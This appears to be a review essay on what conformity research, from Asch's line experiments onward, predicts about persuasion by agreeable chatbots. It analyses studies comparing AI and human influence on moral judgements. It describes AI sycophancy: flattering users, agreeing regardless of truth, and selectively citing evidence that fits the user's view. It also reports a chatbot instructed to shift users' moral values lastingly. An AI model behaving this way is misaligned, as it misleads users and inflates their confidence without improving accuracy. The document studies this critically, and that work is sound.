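# What conformity and social-proof research predicts about persuasion by agreeable AI

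## Conformity, social proof and what changes when one machine agrees

Conformity is a change in what a person says or believes towards the position of other people. A committee member who prefers one candidate, hears four colleagues back another and then votes with them has conformed, even if her private opinion hasn't changed. Social proof is a narrower idea. It means that people take what others do or think as evidence of what is right. The textbook chapter *Conformity*, by Adetula, Adetula and colleagues, gives the example of booksellers who put a "best-seller" label on a cover.

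Psychologists have studied conformity and social proof since the middle of the twentieth century, nearly always as influence by other people. Hundreds of millions of people now also take advice from chatbots. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users by February 2026. Chatbots tend to side with the user. It is unclear how well the older research predicts the effect of that agreement, because it mostly dealt with a different situation.

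### Why people go along with others

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard complained that experimenters used "group influence" loosely to cover several things, and they divided it into two kinds. Normative influence is "an influence to conform with the positive expectations of another", which means going along with others to be accepted or to avoid disapproval. Informational influence is "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". OpenTextBC's *Influencing and Conforming* gives an example of each. People yield to normative influence when they buy shoes they can't really afford in order to fit in, and to informational influence when they follow the crowd through an airport because it probably knows the way to the baggage carousel.

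Normative and informational influence usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. A person can repeat in public something he disbelieves, and he can also accept a rival's word as good evidence without wanting to please the rival. Informational influence normally changes what people privately think, whereas someone who conforms only for approval may drop the opinion as soon as the others leave the room.

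Deutsch and Gerard expected normative influence to be stronger among people who form a group, and weaker when a person believes that nobody can tell which answer is his. They also expected people who are uncertain of their own judgement to be more open to both normative and informational influence. Doubt about the others' judgement should weaken informational influence.

Psychologists have disagreed about whether majorities sway people mainly through normative or informational influence. *Social Influence*, a review of the field by Cialdini and Goldstein (2004), describes two rival accounts. Serge Moscovici's conversion theory treats the influence of a majority as normative, while Diane Mackie's objective consensus approach treats it as informational, since many people agreeing looks like a sign that they are right. If majorities work mainly through the discomfort of standing out, a lone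 chatbot can exert very little of that pressure, but if they work mainly as evidence, a chatbot that people believe to be well informed might have a fair part of a crowd's influence by itself.

### Agreeing, choosing arguments, flattering

An agreeable AI is a chatbot that takes the user's side, either by default or on instruction. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with, support or flatter the user whether or not this is warranted. The two overlap but differ, since the user is sometimes right and a chatbot that agrees is then correct. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) points out that ordinary politeness can also look like sycophancy while doing no harm.

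In people, sycophancy implies a motive, as when a junior employee praises the boss's plan to win a promotion. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, stress that a chatbot has no such aim. They trace its agreement to the text it learned from and to training objectives that favour agreement over criticism. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, likewise attribute part of it to training on human feedback, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly.

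"Agreement" covers at least three things a chatbot can do. Suppose a user writes that he is inclined to lend his brother a large sum. The chatbot can say that he should lend the money. It can select arguments that support the loan, mentioning the brother's new job but not the two earlier loans he never repaid. Or it can flatter the user by calling him generous. A single reply may do one or more of these.

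*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines sycophantic agreement with a stated claim in a way that works wherever a correct answer exists. If a user claims that a sum comes to 5 and the model agrees, the agreement is genuine when the answer is 5 and sycophantic when it is 6. Personal questions offer no such check, and a model can side with a user by contradicting what he says. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who says he thinks he did something wrong. A reply that he did nothing wrong contradicts his statement but tells him what he was hoping to hear. They call this social sycophancy, in which the model affirms the user's actions, perspectives and self-image, whether or not it agrees with his explicit claims.

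Selecting arguments is harder to spot, because every item in the reply can be true. Batista and Griffiths treat it as a sampling problem. A fair adviser draws each piece of evidence, d, from the world as it is, or p(d | true process), while a sycophantic one draws it from p(d | h\*), where h\* is the hypothesis the user has just stated. The user cannot see the difference, so they treat each example as independent evidence and grow more confident with every one. Even a perfectly rational user would be misled in the same way if they wrongly believed the sample was fair.

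Flattery is another distinct case because its object is the user. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) define praise from an AI as a positive evaluation of the user's attributes, performance or products. A model can therefore disagree with a user while praising them lavishly, or agree without praising them at all. They count praise as sycophantic only when it exceeds what is warranted. For each kind of praise, the excess is roughly max(0, P − W), where P is the praise in the reply and W is the praise warranted. W rises with the quality of the contribution relative to what one would expect of that person, so warm congratulations for solving 5 + 5 would suit a child but be excessive for a professor of mathematics.

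These distinctions correspond loosely to different routes of influence. A selection of arguments can work only as information. A bare "yes, you are right" might also work as information, if the user thinks the source is competent, or as mild approval. Flattery appeals to the wish to keep a favourable view of oneself, which Cialdini and Goldstein list as a separate motive alongside accuracy and good relations with others. So an experiment that increases selective argument, bare agreement and flattery together can show that an agreeable chatbot has an effect, but not which of them produced it.

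### Being contradicted and being confirmed

Classic research on conformity starts from a disagreement. In the best-known example, Solomon Asch's line experiments of the 1950s, one participant judged the length of lines after a group of actors had unanimously given a plainly wrong answer. Deutsch and Gerard described a conflict between two sources of evidence the participant had every reason to trust, his own eyes and the other people in the room.

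An agreeable AI sides with the user, so his view doesn't conflict with the reply. People can conform only when their view differs from that of others, and here the two hardly differ. Someone who rates a policy 6 on a seven-point scale cannot sensibly be said to conform to a chatbot that also likes the policy, but he can still move to 7, or stay at 6 and feel more certain. The outcomes worth measuring are therefore certainty and attitude extremity, which is how far an opinion lies from the middle of the scale. An effect is polarising if it moves a person further in the direction of his first leaning, and depolarising if it moves him back from it.

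An agreeable chatbot most closely resembles the ally in the older experiments, one other person who sides with the participant against a majority. The comparison is incomplete because an ally requires a majority to oppose. A user alone with a chatbot faces no majority in the conversation, but he may face one elsewhere, such as a family that has spent the week telling him he is wrong. If nobody disagrees with him, the chatbot looks more like a discussion partner who shares his views.

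The predicted effect of an agreeable AI depends on whether it more closely resembles an ally or a like-minded partner. An ally protects independent judgement, which helped in Asch's experiments because the participant was right and the majority was wrong. A like-minded partner may let a view harden whether or not it is right. The same reply could have either effect, depending on what the user already believed and who else has been talking to him.

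Bibb Latané's dynamic social impact theory, which Cialdini and Goldstein summarise, suggests why agreement might influence people even without a crowd. In this theory, people tend to follow the majority in their immediate surroundings, so minority opinions survive in clusters where each believer has neighbours who agree. A chatbot that agrees with everyone gives every user one such neighbour, wherever they live and whatever they believe. It is unclear whether a single artificial neighbour would have much influence.

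Deutsch and Gerard argued that people also feel pressure to stick to their own judgement, and that this pressure grows when someone else also expects it of them. A user who types his opinion before the chatbot answers has slightly committed himself to it, and an approving reply might strengthen that commitment.

An experiment that compares confirmation with contradiction also needs a no-chat control group, which decides without talking to any AI. If people come away from an agreeable chatbot with firmer views than people who talked to a disagreeable one, either chatbot could have caused the difference, and the control group is needed to tell which one did.

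### What a machine lacks, and what it may have

A single chatbot lacks the social proof of a group, and adding more chatbots would not obviously provide it. Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* that each person in a human group is a separate source of knowledge, while anyone can set up several AI agents on the same data. Five agents that agree may therefore represent only one opinion.

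A conversation with a chatbot also usually has no audience. Human flattery and deference often take place in front of colleagues or guests, who may admire the exchange or mock it. Du and colleagues call the AI version a "private mirror", which reflects the user's view of himself with no bystander to correct it. A chatbot has no power to exclude the user socially, and he can end the conversation whenever he likes.

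Deutsch and Gerard imagined a person who judges which of two lines is longer in an optical illusion, then learns that a measuring instrument he believes to be infallible gave the other answer. He might well change his mind, they wrote, but one could call that normative influence only "in the most indirect sense". Unlike an agreeable chatbot, their instrument contradicts its user. But its influence rests entirely on its reputation for accuracy, and a chatbot may have a stronger reputation for accuracy than a human acquaintance does.

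People may credit a chatbot with expertise. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which people defer to algorithms because they believe computation is objective and superior to their own judgement. According to Song and colleagues, however, people tend to see AI knowledge as broad but generic, and weak on the personal context a friend would have. A chatbot may also seem neutral. It has no stake in whether a user lends money to his brother and nothing to gain from a compliment, so he has less reason to discount its approval than a salesman's. It isn't neutral, though, if training has tilted its answers towards agreement. A chatbot will go over a subject again at any hour, even after a friend would have tired of it, and Batista and Griffiths mention conversations that run for hours or even days. It also writes new text each time, whereas a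 search engine can only pick from existing pages.

Reeves and Nass (1996) argued that people's dealings with computers are "fundamentally social and natural". In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) argued that people apply social rules to computers without thinking about it, which would explain why flattery from a program might please them. If the same holds for modern chatbots, a machine's approval could carry some normative influence even without an audience.

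### Six predictions

Applied to one agreeable chatbot, the older research and the arguments built on it yield six predictions.

1. One source sways people less than a unanimous group does. Several people who agree look like several independent checks, and going against all of them is more uncomfortable than going against one.

2. Without an audience, only informational influence remains. This is a stronger claim than Deutsch and Gerard made. They predicted that anonymity would reduce normative influence, and they doubted that anybody could remove it completely from a person who has grown up among others.

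3. An ally helps people hold out against a majority. A user with a chatbot on his side should give less ground to friends or strangers who think he is wrong.

4. Reports of what others do shift behaviour modestly. Cialdini and Goldstein distinguish descriptive norms, which concern what people typically do, from injunctive norms, which concern what people typically approve of. A chatbot can pass on a report of either sort, but the crowd in the report then supplies the social proof, and the chatbot is only the messenger.

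5. Agreement raises confidence and extremity but not accuracy. A reply fitted to the user's opinion tells him little about the world that he did not already believe, though he may take it for a second opinion.

6. People return to those who agree with them. Psychologists call the preference validation-seeking: people favour company and information that confirm what they already think of themselves or the world. Cheng and colleagues reason that people value both the good opinion of others and their own good opinion of themselves, and an agreeable chatbot offers support for both without asking the user to change anything.

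## Asch's line experiments: an opposing majority and a single ally

The first three predictions, about single sources, audiences and allies, come largely from the line experiments that Solomon Asch ran with American college students around 1950. In the basic version, one student faced a unanimous group. In other versions, Asch changed the number of opponents or gave the student a partner. He therefore measured the effects of a single opponent and of a single ally, and a chatbot can be either one to its user.

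### The procedure

Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, describes the procedure in detail. One of Asch's helpers would ask a fellow student to join an experiment on visual judgement that was short of one person. The newcomer found a group already waiting, usually seven to nine students, who were all working with the experimenter. They sat in two rows and left him the second-to-last seat, so that he would hear nearly everyone else answer before his turn.

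The experimenter then put two cards at the front of the room. One had a single vertical line. The other had three lines, numbered 1 to 3, only one of which was as long as the line on the first card. The students called out the number of the matching line in seating order, over 18 trials with different lines. On six "neutral" trials, including the first two, the group answered correctly, which made it look trustworthy. On the other 12, the critical trials, every member of the group gave the same wrong number. The line they chose was 0.75 to 1.75 inches too long or too short.

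Nobody openly pressured the student. Asch had told the others to speak firmly, but without arguing with him, looking straight at him or acting surprised. The experimenter noted each answer without comment, and afterwards interviewed the student and explained the deception.

In the control group, 37 students from a similar college wrote down their answers without knowing anyone else's. Thirty-five of them made no mistakes on the critical trials, and the group's error rate was 0.7 per cent, compared with 36.8 per cent among the 123 students who faced a majority.

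The interviews revealed both informational and normative influence. Asch (1955) reports in *Opinions and Social Pressure* that some students quickly decided they were wrong and the majority was right. Some went along to avoid spoiling the experimenter's results. Others took the disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves, which they felt they had to hide. All those who yielded underestimated how often they had done so.

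### Most of the answers were independent

In Asch's experiments, 63.2 per cent of the answers on critical trials went against the majority. The experiments are famous as a demonstration of conformity, but the British Psychological Society has pointed out that one could equally call this result a powerful demonstration of people's confidence in their own eyes. The Society's *The line between conformity and resistance* reports that 76 per cent of the students conformed at least once, which supports the more familiar reading.

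Individual scores varied widely, so the average error rate of 36.8 per cent describes few of the students well. In Asch's table, 29 of the 123 students never gave a wrong answer, while six gave one on all 12 critical trials. Most students resisted on most trials, and the median was three errors. But 35 students erred eight times or more, and together they made about 62 per cent of all the errors.

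Asch made the point about independence himself. He thought his colleagues had been too quick to assume that people submit to groups uncritically, and he wrote that the lines affected the answers more than the majority did. The criticism therefore applies more to later retellings than to his own reports. Still, people working alone almost never got the answer wrong, so an error rate above a third is a large effect. Most of what people ask a chatbot about is less clear-cut than the length of a line.

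### One, two and three opponents

In another series Asch varied the number of opponents. A student facing a single opponent gave the wrong answer 3.6 per cent of the time. With two opponents the rate was 13.6 per cent, and with three it was 31.8 per cent. It hardly changed after that, at 35.1 per cent with four opponents, 37.1 per cent with seven and 31.2 per cent with fifteen.

These figures are hard to square with the best-known formula for social influence. Bibb Latané's social impact theory of 1981, the forerunner of the dynamic version mentioned earlier, puts it as

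I = sN^t, with t below 1.

Here I is the impact on a person, N is the number of people exerting influence, s is a constant that depends on the situation, and t determines how fast the impact grows as N increases. With t below 1, each additional person adds less than the one before. If t were 0.5, four people would have only twice the impact of one. The first person would add the most, so a single chatbot could have a good part of a crowd's influence.

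A simple test is to divide the impact of three opponents by the impact of one. The constant s cancels out and leaves 3^t, which has to be less than 3 if t is less than 1. Three opponents should thus produce fewer than three times as many errors as one. In Asch's figures they produce 31.8 / 3.6, or 8.8 times as many. Solving for t gives

t = ln(8.8) / ln(3) ≈ 1.98.

Going from one opponent to two gives an exponent t of 1.92, and going from two to three gives 2.09. Influence grew roughly with the square of the number of opponents, whereas the formula predicts that it grows more slowly than the number itself. Subtracting the 0.7 per cent of errors that people make without opposition raises t to about 2.2. From three opponents to four, t drops to 0.34, and between three and fifteen it is about zero. The formula allows for a flattening curve, but it fails between one and three opponents, the range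 that matters for a single machine.

Bond (2005), in *Group Size and Conformity*, compares Latané's formula with three rivals. Brian Mullen proposed that people conform more as they become more conscious of standing out, and he measured that self-consciousness by the majority's share of the whole group, N/(N + 1). Stasser and Davis squared that ratio for cases involving normative pressure, because a person has to take in the majority's message and then yield to it. Tanford and Penrod proposed an S-shaped curve with a ceiling. Bond chose the constants so that all four curves give nearly the same result for three opponents. The table compares the percentages calculated from his constants with the error rates in Asch's 1955 article.

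| Opponents | Asch | Latané | Mullen | Stasser and Davis | Tanford and Penrod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 20 | 22 | 15 | 8 |
| 2 | 13.6 | 28 | 29 | 26 | 29 |
| 3 | 31.8 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 4 | 35.1 | 38 | 35 | 38 | 33 |
| 15 | 31.2 | 70 | 41 | 52 | 33 |

All four curves overestimate the effect of one opponent, and Latané's curve predicts more than five times the observed rate. The S-shaped curve comes closest for one opponent and for fifteen, but its prediction for two is far too high.

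Latané's formula could be defended on the grounds that it describes impact, while Asch counted wrong answers spoken aloud. A student might feel some pressure from one opponent and still answer correctly, because he errs only when the pressure outweighs what he can plainly see. Errors could then rise steeply between one opponent and three even if the pressure grew slowly.

The data are also weaker than their fame suggests. Bond notes that the 1955 article gives no sample sizes for the different majorities, and that Asch's reports disagree about the size of some groups. The largest had 16 members in one report and 10 to 15 in another. Bond's meta-analysis, which statistically pools earlier results, covers 125 experiments, but only four of them used a single opponent.

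### Why one opponent had so little effect

Asch's explanation was mainly about information. One person who sees the lines differently may just have poor eyesight, but three who agree look like a fair sample of what anyone would see, and a fourth or a tenth adds little.

Campbell and Fairey, whose 1989 work Bond reviews, attributed the weak effect of a single opponent to normative influence. People often disagree with one other person without feeling ashamed. Disagreeing becomes uncomfortable only when several others agree with each other, so normative influence should follow an S-shaped curve as the majority grows. Informational influence should follow a curve like Latané's, because the first source provides the most information and later ones largely repeat it.

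They tested this by asking 210 students to estimate numbers of dots. The first source made the biggest difference when the students had little chance to study the dots and the others' answer was only moderately off. The step from one source to three mattered more when the students could study the dots properly and the others' answer was extreme. Latané and Davis also found a curve like the one Latané's formula describes when 1,008 students privately gave opinions after learning the views of people who weren't present.

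Someone asking a chatbot for advice is usually closer to these last students than to Asch's. They answer in private, face no group, and often can't check the answer. For them the first source could matter a lot, even though the formula fails on Asch's figures. Bond concludes that no single curve fits every situation. In his meta-analysis, the effect of adding opponents depended on whether people answered publicly and whether they sat with the majority or in separate booths.

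### The effect of one ally

In some sessions Asch gave the student a partner who answered correctly, either a second student unaware of the plan or a helper told to answer truthfully. Errors fell to a quarter of the rate under a unanimous majority. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, cite a steeper drop from Asch's first report in 1951, from about 32 per cent to 5.5 per cent, a fall to about a sixth. The 1955 article covers both kinds of partner, which may explain the difference.

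Students felt warmly towards their partner and said that he gave them confidence, but they denied that he was the reason they had stayed independent. If people are equally unaware of how a chatbot's support affects them, users' own reports will be weak evidence of whether it influenced them.

The partner might have helped because he was right, or because he broke the group's unanimity. To separate the two, Asch brought in a dissenter who disagreed with both the majority and the student. In some sessions the majority chose the worst line and the dissenter chose one closer to the correct length, which reduced the majority's effect by about a third. In others the dissenter chose the worst line and the majority chose one closer to the correct length, and errors fell to 9 per cent. It seems that a dissenter can help a person resist a group without being right, or even agreeing with that person.

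The ally's protection ended when he changed sides. In one version the partner answered correctly for six trials, and 18 of 27 students made no errors in that time. He then joined the majority, and the students began to err about as often as those who had been alone from the start. Asch suspected that the desertion itself had caused some of these errors, so he ran the experiment again with a partner who left partway through, having said beforehand that he had an appointment with the dean. Errors still rose after he left, but less sharply.

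### Answering in public and in private

Asch's students always had to speak in front of the people they contradicted. Deutsch and Gerard tested how much that mattered with 101 students at New York University. In the face-to-face condition, each student sat with three confederates posing as participants. In the anonymous condition, students sat behind partitions, pressed buttons, and saw lights that supposedly showed the answers of three others. Everyone judged two series of lines, one with the lines in view and one from memory, for a total of 24 critical trials.

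Students made an average of 7.08 errors face to face and 5.92 when anonymous, or roughly 30 and 25 per cent of the critical trials. Anonymity therefore reduced errors by only about a sixth. This probably underestimates normative influence, since many of the students hadn't understood that the others could not identify their answers. The exact proportion is also uncertain because each condition had only 13 students. But the result suggests that a source can have considerable influence even when people answer anonymously.

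Another of Deutsch and Gerard's conditions complicates the prediction that only informational influence remains when nobody is watching. They told 15 anonymous students that their group was competing with others and that each member of the five most accurate groups would win a pair of theatre tickets. The students made an average of 12.47 errors, more than double the average in the ordinary anonymous condition. Seven of the 15 mentioned feeling obliged to the others in their group, which nobody in the ordinary condition did. Evidently people can feel normative pressure from others who can't see them, provided they feel an obligation to those people. A user alone with a chatbot has no teammates to feel obliged to.

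Writing an answer down first had a larger effect than anonymity. Face-to-face students who wrote down their own judgement before hearing the others averaged 1.67 errors instead of 7.08, even though they didn't sign the sheet and threw it away after the first series. Among anonymous students, writing on a pad that they wiped clean after each trial reduced errors less, from 5.92 to 3.90. By the same logic, a chatbot that contradicts a user should be less persuasive if the user has already typed out an opinion.

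### Replications

Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, meta-analysed 133 studies from 17 countries that used Asch's line task. Conformity in the American studies had declined since the 1950s, and levels elsewhere varied with how individualist or collectivist a country was. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, cite an average error rate of 25 per cent across 44 strict replications from the same meta-analysis. This is about two thirds of Asch's figure but still far above the rate for people judging alone.

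Franzen and Mader ran their own version of Asch's experiment at the University of Bern in 2021, recruiting 210 students and analysing the answers of 202. Each student sat with five confederates, who gave wrong answers on six of ten line tasks. The error rate was 33 per cent. Dolan (2023), in *Scientists revisit Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments*, quotes Franzen and Mader as saying they had thought Asch's findings overstated. Neither of the study's two groups judged the lines without confederates, so some errors on the harder tasks might have happened anyway.

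About half the students earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer. Their error rate was 25 per cent, so a small payment reduced conformity without eliminating it. Earlier experiments on payment had conflicting results. Franzen and Mader describe one by Robert Baron and colleagues in which payment cut conformity by about half when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. This makes sense if people who care about being right trust their own eyes when they can see clearly and turn to others when they can't. People with a lot at stake in a difficult decision may therefore be more open to advice, including a chatbot's.

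The Bern students also answered five yes-or-no political questions after hearing the confederates' answers. When the group said yes to more power for trade unions, 72 per cent of students agreed, compared with 29 per cent when the group said no. Across the five questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points. Franzen and Mader call this a conformity rate of 38 per cent and compare it with the result for lines, but the two numbers measure different things, because the political figure combines the effects of two groups pushing in opposite directions. If both groups had equal influence, each shifted the students' answers by about 19 points. The students also answered aloud, so they may have changed their answers without changing their opinions.

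Mallinson and Hatemi (2018) write in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* that attempts to repeat Asch's work have had varying success. In a Japanese experiment that Franzen and Mader review, participants wore polarising glasses that made one person see different lines from everyone else, so the experiment needed no actors. The 16 women in the minority conformed about as much as Asch's students, while the 10 men did not conform at all.

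The effect of a unanimous majority has replicated well, though at a somewhat lower level than Asch reported. The replications give less support to his figure for a single opponent. They also provide little evidence about the ally effect, since Bond left out studies with a divided majority and Franzen and Mader gave no participant a partner. Bond does accept the effect, citing a 1975 review by Vernon Allen, and writes that breaking the majority's unanimity can more or less eliminate conformity.

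### What this predicts for one machine

Asch's results suggest that one chatbot contradicting a user should exert little pressure. A lone opponent produced errors on fewer than one trial in 25, and a single chatbot cannot make a user feel outnumbered. This prediction is most reliable when the user can check the answer and has already committed to it, and much less reliable for hard questions, where the first source may have the most influence. Asch's lone opponent was also a fellow student with no apparent advantage in judging the lines, whereas many people think a chatbot knows more than they do. The experiments on moral dilemmas, described next, directly compare an AI with a group of people.

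A single chatbot that agrees with a user could have a much larger effect by helping him resist a human majority. Someone whose whole family thinks he should apologise for a quarrel is in a similar position to Asch's student, and a chatbot that agrees with him means the opposition is no longer unanimous. The chatbot wouldn't have to be right to have this effect, since even a badly mistaken dissenter reduced conformity in Asch's experiments.

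This assumes that people treat a machine's support like a person's. Among humans, the source of an opinion clearly matters. In an experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues that Soffer and colleagues describe, people conformed 58 per cent of the time to a majority from their own group and 8 per cent of the time to one from another group. If users see a chatbot as an outsider, its support may influence them less than a friend's.

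Asch's ally also sat in the room and spoke up in front of the majority. A user who talks to a chatbot and later faces his family without it is more like the student whose partner left the room to see the dean, so he should keep some of the protection against group pressure but not all of it. If he then tells the chatbot his family's side and it switches to their view, he may end up no more independent than if he had never asked.

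## Moral dilemmas: one AI compared with six people

Unlike the lone opponent in Asch's experiments, an AI can give reasons for its answer, which may make it harder to ignore. Venerina and colleagues compared one AI with a group of six people, using moral questions instead of Asch's line lengths. Both the AI and the group contradicted the participants, so the results are relevant mainly to the first two predictions, about single sources and audiences, and only indirectly to an AI that agrees with its user.

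### The experiment

The 165 participants were split at random into four groups of about 41, and all judged the same 18 dilemmas. Nearly all the dilemmas were variants of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone can save five people, but only if one other person dies. In one version, a man on a footbridge can push a stranger in front of a runaway railcar, slowing it enough for five others to survive.

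The control group answered without hearing anyone else's opinion. Each person in the human group joined a video call with six confederates, who answered aloud in turn and always agreed with each other. The participant spoke third from last, after four of the confederates. The confederates gave conventional answers on six dilemmas and went against common moral opinion on the other 12, the critical ones.

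For the remaining two groups, a hidden experimenter played scripted answers recorded in a robotic voice. Participants believed the answers came from an autonomous AI. One group heard only the answers, while the other also heard a sentence or two of justification, such as that an option would save more lives.

Venerina and colleagues scored each person by how far his answers lay, on average, from a set of "predicted" answers:

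D = (1/n) × Σ |answer − predicted answer|

Here n is the number of dilemmas, and a lower D means more conformity. D averaged 1.12 in the human group, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.56 for the AI without. The AI without reasons had significantly less influence than the human group or the AI with reasons. The difference between those two could be due to chance.

The index is hard to interpret. Venerina and colleagues write that they derived the predicted answers from the control group. Taken literally, a low score would mean that a person answered like someone under no influence. The scores make sense only if the predicted answers were the scripted ones, which the experimenters had chosen to oppose the control group's. In the method section, they also describe the choices as binary, but the printed dilemmas have a five-point scale. They describe the script as deontological, meaning that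 it put duties and prohibitions first, but write in the discussion that the AI moved people towards saving the greater number. Since there is no score for the control group, one can't tell whether the AI without reasons influenced anyone.

### What people said and what they wrote

After speaking, each participant also entered an answer on an individual form. The written answer differed from the spoken one in 56 per cent of cases in the human group, 2.6 per cent with the AI that gave reasons, and 0.8 per cent with the AI that gave none.

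Comparing what people say in front of the group with what they write privately tests for normative influence. Someone who went along only for approval should return to his own view in writing, while someone who accepted the group's answer as evidence should write the same answer he gave aloud. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) notes that normative influence is more likely to appear when other people are watching.

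By this test, much of the six people's influence was normative. If every mismatch came from a participant agreeing aloud and then disagreeing on paper, people went along with the group insincerely more than half the time. In comparison, Asch's students, who could see the right answer, erred on 37 per cent of critical trials.

The 0.8 per cent for the AI without reasons is not very informative, because people who ignored the AI had no conforming answer to take back. The 2.6 per cent for the AI with reasons is more informative, because people who heard reasons conformed more than those who heard bare answers. They also kept their answers on paper, as one would expect if the influence was informational.

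This also affects how to interpret the near tie between the AI that gave reasons and the human group. Venerina and colleagues don't specify whether the index uses spoken or written answers. If it uses spoken answers, the human group's score includes a lot of agreement that people dropped a moment later, and the AI probably influenced what people actually thought more than the group did.

The interviews fit this account, though Venerina and colleagues offer them only as illustration. Some people in the human group described anxiety and fear of judgement. One participant whose AI gave no reasons asked, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." Those whose AI gave reasons tended to describe it as a guide with built-in moral norms. The mood questionnaires fit the account less well. Negative feelings rose slightly in all four groups, including the control group, and facing six people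 who disagreed made no detectable difference.

The small gap may also be due more to the lack of an audience than to the adviser being an AI. People who heard the AI had no peers listening, and they might have been just as consistent after hearing one human adviser explain his reasoning.

A stronger test would include private answers before and after the public one. Bocian, Gonidis and Everett (2024), in *Moral conformity in a digital world*, collected private answers beforehand. Their 103 Polish students judged privately whether the people in 20 short stories were mainly good or bad. Two weeks later, three confederates contradicted each student's earlier answers, and the students switched 43 per cent of the time. Some might have changed their answers anyway, since the experimenters had chosen behaviour that people find only moderately wrong. In a second experiment, 138 people faced a group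 of avatars in virtual reality and switched 28 per cent of the time. It made no difference whether they believed humans or an AI controlled the avatars, so an AI may be able to exert group pressure if it appears as a group.

Venerina and colleagues suggest that an AI's reasons may change attitudes beyond the conversation, but their participants filled in the form straight after speaking. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) provides better evidence of lasting change. Fifty-three people discussed four moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to make their judgements stricter or more lenient, and four with a control chatbot. The first chatbot shifted their judgements in the intended direction by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, and two weeks later the shift had grown to between 1.0 and 2.1. The control chatbot had no effect. The experiment didn't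 include a human persuader, so it can't show whether a person's influence would have lasted as well.

### Did the reasons matter?

The six confederates differed from the AI with reasons in number, in being human, and in never explaining their answers. Six people who gave reasons might have had far more influence than the AI, and one person who gave reasons might have had about as much.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, separately varied the source of advice and whether it came with reasons. They gave 1,269 people the footbridge dilemma with a short piece of advice, attributed either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral adviser. Half the versions included an argument, and the other half only a recommendation. The table gives the percentage who then thought it right to push the stranger.

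| Source of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75 | 18 |
| Moral adviser, no argument | 78 | 19 |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70 | 27 |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77 | 23 |

The advice had a large effect, but neither the argument nor the source made a significant difference. Krügel and colleagues think that people facing a painful choice welcome any advice that lets them escape it, and find reasons for following it afterwards. Those who followed ChatGPT rated it a weaker moral authority than the moral adviser, yet found its identically worded advice more plausible.

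This conflicts with the large effect of reasons in the Moscow experiment. Repetition may explain the difference. Krügel's participants read one piece of advice, and either recommendation was defensible, while Venerina's participants heard a machine give 12 answers that most people would reject. Without explanations, the machine may have seemed broken, and several interviewees said the AI needed more training. Reasons may be unnecessary for a single piece of advice but still help a source stay credible when it keeps giving strange answers.

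### How close the AI came to the group

Venerina and colleagues call the AI with reasons and the human majority functionally equivalent, but a non-significant difference doesn't establish equivalence, especially with about 41 people in each group. The reported difference is 0.106 with a standard error of 0.150, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.19 to 0.40. Their t statistic implies a smaller standard error of about 0.11, which narrows the interval to −0.11 to 0.32. Both intervals include anything from a slight advantage for the AI to a clear advantage for the group. For comparison, the gap between the group and the AI without reasons was about 0.4.

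To show equivalence, researchers must decide how large a difference would matter and check that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit in either direction. In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) had 60 people diagnose imaginary patients with advice from human and AI clinicians, and tested whether stronger evidence raised confidence equally for both. The interval for the difference, −0.197 to 0.068, fell just within their limits of ±0.204. The researchers acknowledge that these limits were lenient and that the result rules out only a large difference.

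Another weakness is that the study simulated the AI with recordings, which kept the answers uniform but meant nobody could question them. A real chatbot could adapt its reasons to the listener, which might make it more persuasive, but it could also reply poorly and fail to persuade. The laboratory also belongs to Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops its own AI models. Venerina and colleagues declare no conflict of interest, but their central result needs independent replication.

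### Counting dots and interpreting pictures

Earlier work suggests that an AI should be bad at persuading people on moral questions. *Social influences in the digital era* (Riva, Aureli and Silvestrini, 2022) compared the influence of one AI with that of one person. In the first experiment, 156 people saw between 138 and 288 dots for seven seconds, then two estimates of the number, one labelled as a human's and the other as an AI's. One estimate was 15 per cent too high and the other 15 per cent too low. Participants' own estimates were closer to the AI's, at an average relative distance of 0.26, against 0.31 for the human's. The effect was small, although 121 of the 156 thought the AI more accurate.

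The AI's advice still influenced participants after it was removed. When they later judged the same pictures without help, their estimates were 35 dots higher than at the start if the AI had overestimated, and 16 dots higher if it had underestimated. Riva and colleagues attribute this to informational influence, which can persist without its source because people believe the answer.

In the second experiment, 102 people rated whether the AI's concept or a human's better fitted an evocative picture, on an 11-point scale with one concept at each end. The average rating was 4.74 points from the human's end, about a quarter of a point to the human's side of the midpoint.

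If moral dilemmas resemble the pictures more than the dots, one person should have more influence than one AI. But this pattern may not be stable. Lee, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Conforming to AI vs. humans*, showed 354 Korean adults identical sets of four opinions, labelled with either human names or the names of well-known AI services. Participants conformed more to the opinions with AI labels overall, and this difference did not vary significantly between objective and subjective tasks. Riva and colleagues had warned that their own findings might be specific to the time of their study, and Lee's participants took part three years after ChatGPT appeared. However, none of Lee's tasks involved moral questions.

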